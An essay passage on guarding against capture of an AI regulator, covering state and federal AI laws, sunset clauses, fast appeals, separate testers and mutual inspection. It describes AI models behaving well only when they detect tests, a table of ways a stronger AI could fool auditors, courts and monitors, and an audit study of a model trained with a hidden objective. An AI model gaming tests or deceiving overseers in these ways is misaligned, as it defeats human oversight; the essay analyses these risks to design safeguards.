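Cars provide some of the best evidence for having a second regulator. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. In 2014, university researchers measured far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. California's regulator kept retesting the cars after Volkswagen offered excuses and a software fix. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, when California and the federal government were both threatening to withhold approval of its next models. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test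 would be a similar problem, so testers with different methods would be valuable.

States are already acting as extra regulators of AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Neither law requires a licence, but a president who controlled the federal regulator couldn't stop the two states from requiring these reports.

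The federal government has repeatedly tried to override such laws. A budget bill would have banned state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome. But the three frontier AI bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

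A single national rule has advantages. If every state's paperwork cost $2 million, complying in all 50 would cost $100 million, which OpenAI could afford and a startup couldn't. Separate state laws can therefore protect the biggest companies from competition more than one strict national law would. Unlike the states, the federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons. Without a national rule, one large state can end up setting policy for everybody, including people who can't vote there.

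American car-emissions law offers a compromise. Since 1967, it has let California seek permission for stricter standards, and since 1977 it has let other states copy them. Those states must choose either the federal standard or California's, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could do the same for AI by allowing one stricter alternative to a federal standard. But the federal government can take the permission back. In June 2025, Congress and Trump cancelled it for three of California's newest vehicle rules, and California sued.

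### Agencies with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. Colorado applied the idea to its regulatory agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states soon did something similar. Texas has used sunset reviews to abolish about 40 agencies since 1977 and merge roughly 50 more into others, though many of them were small.

Sunset reviews have done little to reduce occupational licensing. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Licensed workers turn up to defend their licences, while the customers who would save a little money seldom do, as Stigler would have predicted. An AI regulator that protected a few rich companies would have even better-funded defenders. Sunset reviews also take a lot of officials' time, and several states abandoned them.

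A sunset clause can also remove a good policer. After Watergate, Congress passed a law creating independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, and gave it an expiry date. The prosecutors angered Republicans by investigating the Reagan administration and Democrats by investigating Bill Clinton. Congress let the law lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in 1999. Some critics had good objections, such as that the prosecutors had unlimited budgets, but the decision belonged to politicians whom the prosecutors might have investigated.

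For AI, putting expiry dates on particular powers would be safer than putting one on the whole regulator. Emergency orders are the obvious choice. In American federal courts, an emergency order that a judge issues without hearing the other side normally lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. A regulator's order to halt a training project could lapse in the same way unless the regulator persuaded a court to continue it.

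Carpenter and Moss's distinction between strong and weak capture could guide reviews of longer-lasting powers. Congress would end a power if capture were strong and repair it if capture were weak. Abolishing a power at every sign of influence would often make things worse.

### Quick appeals and separate testers

Judges can overrule a self-serving regulator, but they seldom do so quickly. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic more than five months after the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk. In late 2026, the ranking of the best AI models changed within three weeks, so a company could lose its place in the market even if it won its appeal. A dedicated court that had to rule within 30 days would help, though a hurried judge might allow a dangerous model.

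Another common remedy is to split up a regulator's functions. Until 2010, one US agency earned money for the government by leasing the seabed to oil companies and also policed their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers, the Interior Department gave the two jobs to different agencies. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft, but the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, so the investigators have no earlier approval to defend. Nobody has run an experiment on such splits, and they usually follow disasters that bring other reforms too.

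An agency that both tests and licenses AI models has a reason to overlook problems that would make its past approvals look like mistakes. Giving the testing to a separate body removes that reason but causes more delay and more arguments over who was to blame. The tester must also be independent of the applicant. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Separating testing from licensing would also be a weak safeguard if the testers and the licensing officials answered to the same commerce secretary.

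### If the overseer has better AI

All these remedies assume that critics can understand what the overseer is doing. An overseer with much better AI could defeat each of them in a different way:

| Remedy | How better AI could defeat it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | The AI recognises tests and writes persuasive reports | The same AI for the auditors, on computers they control |
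| Random audits of officials | The AI invents consistent records afterwards | Records lodged with an outsider at the time |
| Monitors answerable to the group | The AI works out which members to win over | Fixed duties to report certain facts publicly |
| Several regulators | The others come to rely on the overseer's AI | Models from different developers |
| Expiry dates | The AI makes an irresistible case for renewal | A replacement ready to take over |
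| Courts | The AI buries judges in plausible arguments | Simple legal limits and experts chosen by the court |

Expiry dates would probably hold up best, because anybody can tell when a date has passed. Auditing would weaken most, since it depends on noticing what the overseer wants to hide.

Some evidence suggests that weaker judges can reach the right answer if both sides have equally good AI. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they hadn't read. Two language models that had read it argued for opposite answers, and people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the models were evenly matched, and they had to argue from a short text that contained the answer. A critic with much worse AI than the overseer would have neither advantage. So a law that let the overseer use an unreleased model might also require the overseer to give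 the same model to its auditors and to the opposing side in court.

### Who checks the checker?

Hurwicz worried that every guardian needs another guardian, but a chain of checkers can stop at someone who has little to gain by lying. In Gujarat, the auditors checked the plants and the colleges checked the auditors. Nobody needed to be perfectly honest for this to work. The colleges never audited these plants for a fee, so they had no customer there to please.

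A monitor and a worker can also check each other. Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from the economist David Rahman, who suggested in 2012 that an employer could test a monitor by secretly creating something for the monitor to find. In Rahman's version, the employer sometimes asks a worker to slack off and then sees whether the monitor reports it. The worker knows what really happened, so the worker is in effect checking the monitor.

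An AI regulator could plant hidden faults in some of the models that it sends to evaluators. Suppose that a careful test costs an evaluator 1 and finds a planted fault 80% of the time, while a lazy evaluator finds none. An evaluator that misses a planted fault loses its fee. Being careful pays if the fee is more than

cost of testing ÷ (share of models with planted faults × chance of finding one)

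If 10% of the models have faults, the fee has to exceed 12.5. If half of them do, a fee of 2.5 is enough, but the regulator would spend much of its money on fake problems.

Researchers at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which couldn't see the model's inner workings or training data, failed. The experiment suggests that evaluators need deep access, but real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones. A developer might also plant easy faults to make its evaluator look good, so it would be better for a rival developer to plant them.

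A loop fails if its members agree to protect each other, like corrupt punishers who never punish one another. It works best when each member wants to catch the others' violations. Under the New START nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Neither side's inspectors were neutral, but they didn't have to be, because each side wanted to find the other's violations.

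American and Chinese inspectors could watch each other's data centres in the same way, provided that neither country's AI was good enough to fool the other's. Either government could also stop letting the other's inspectors in. New START's inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.
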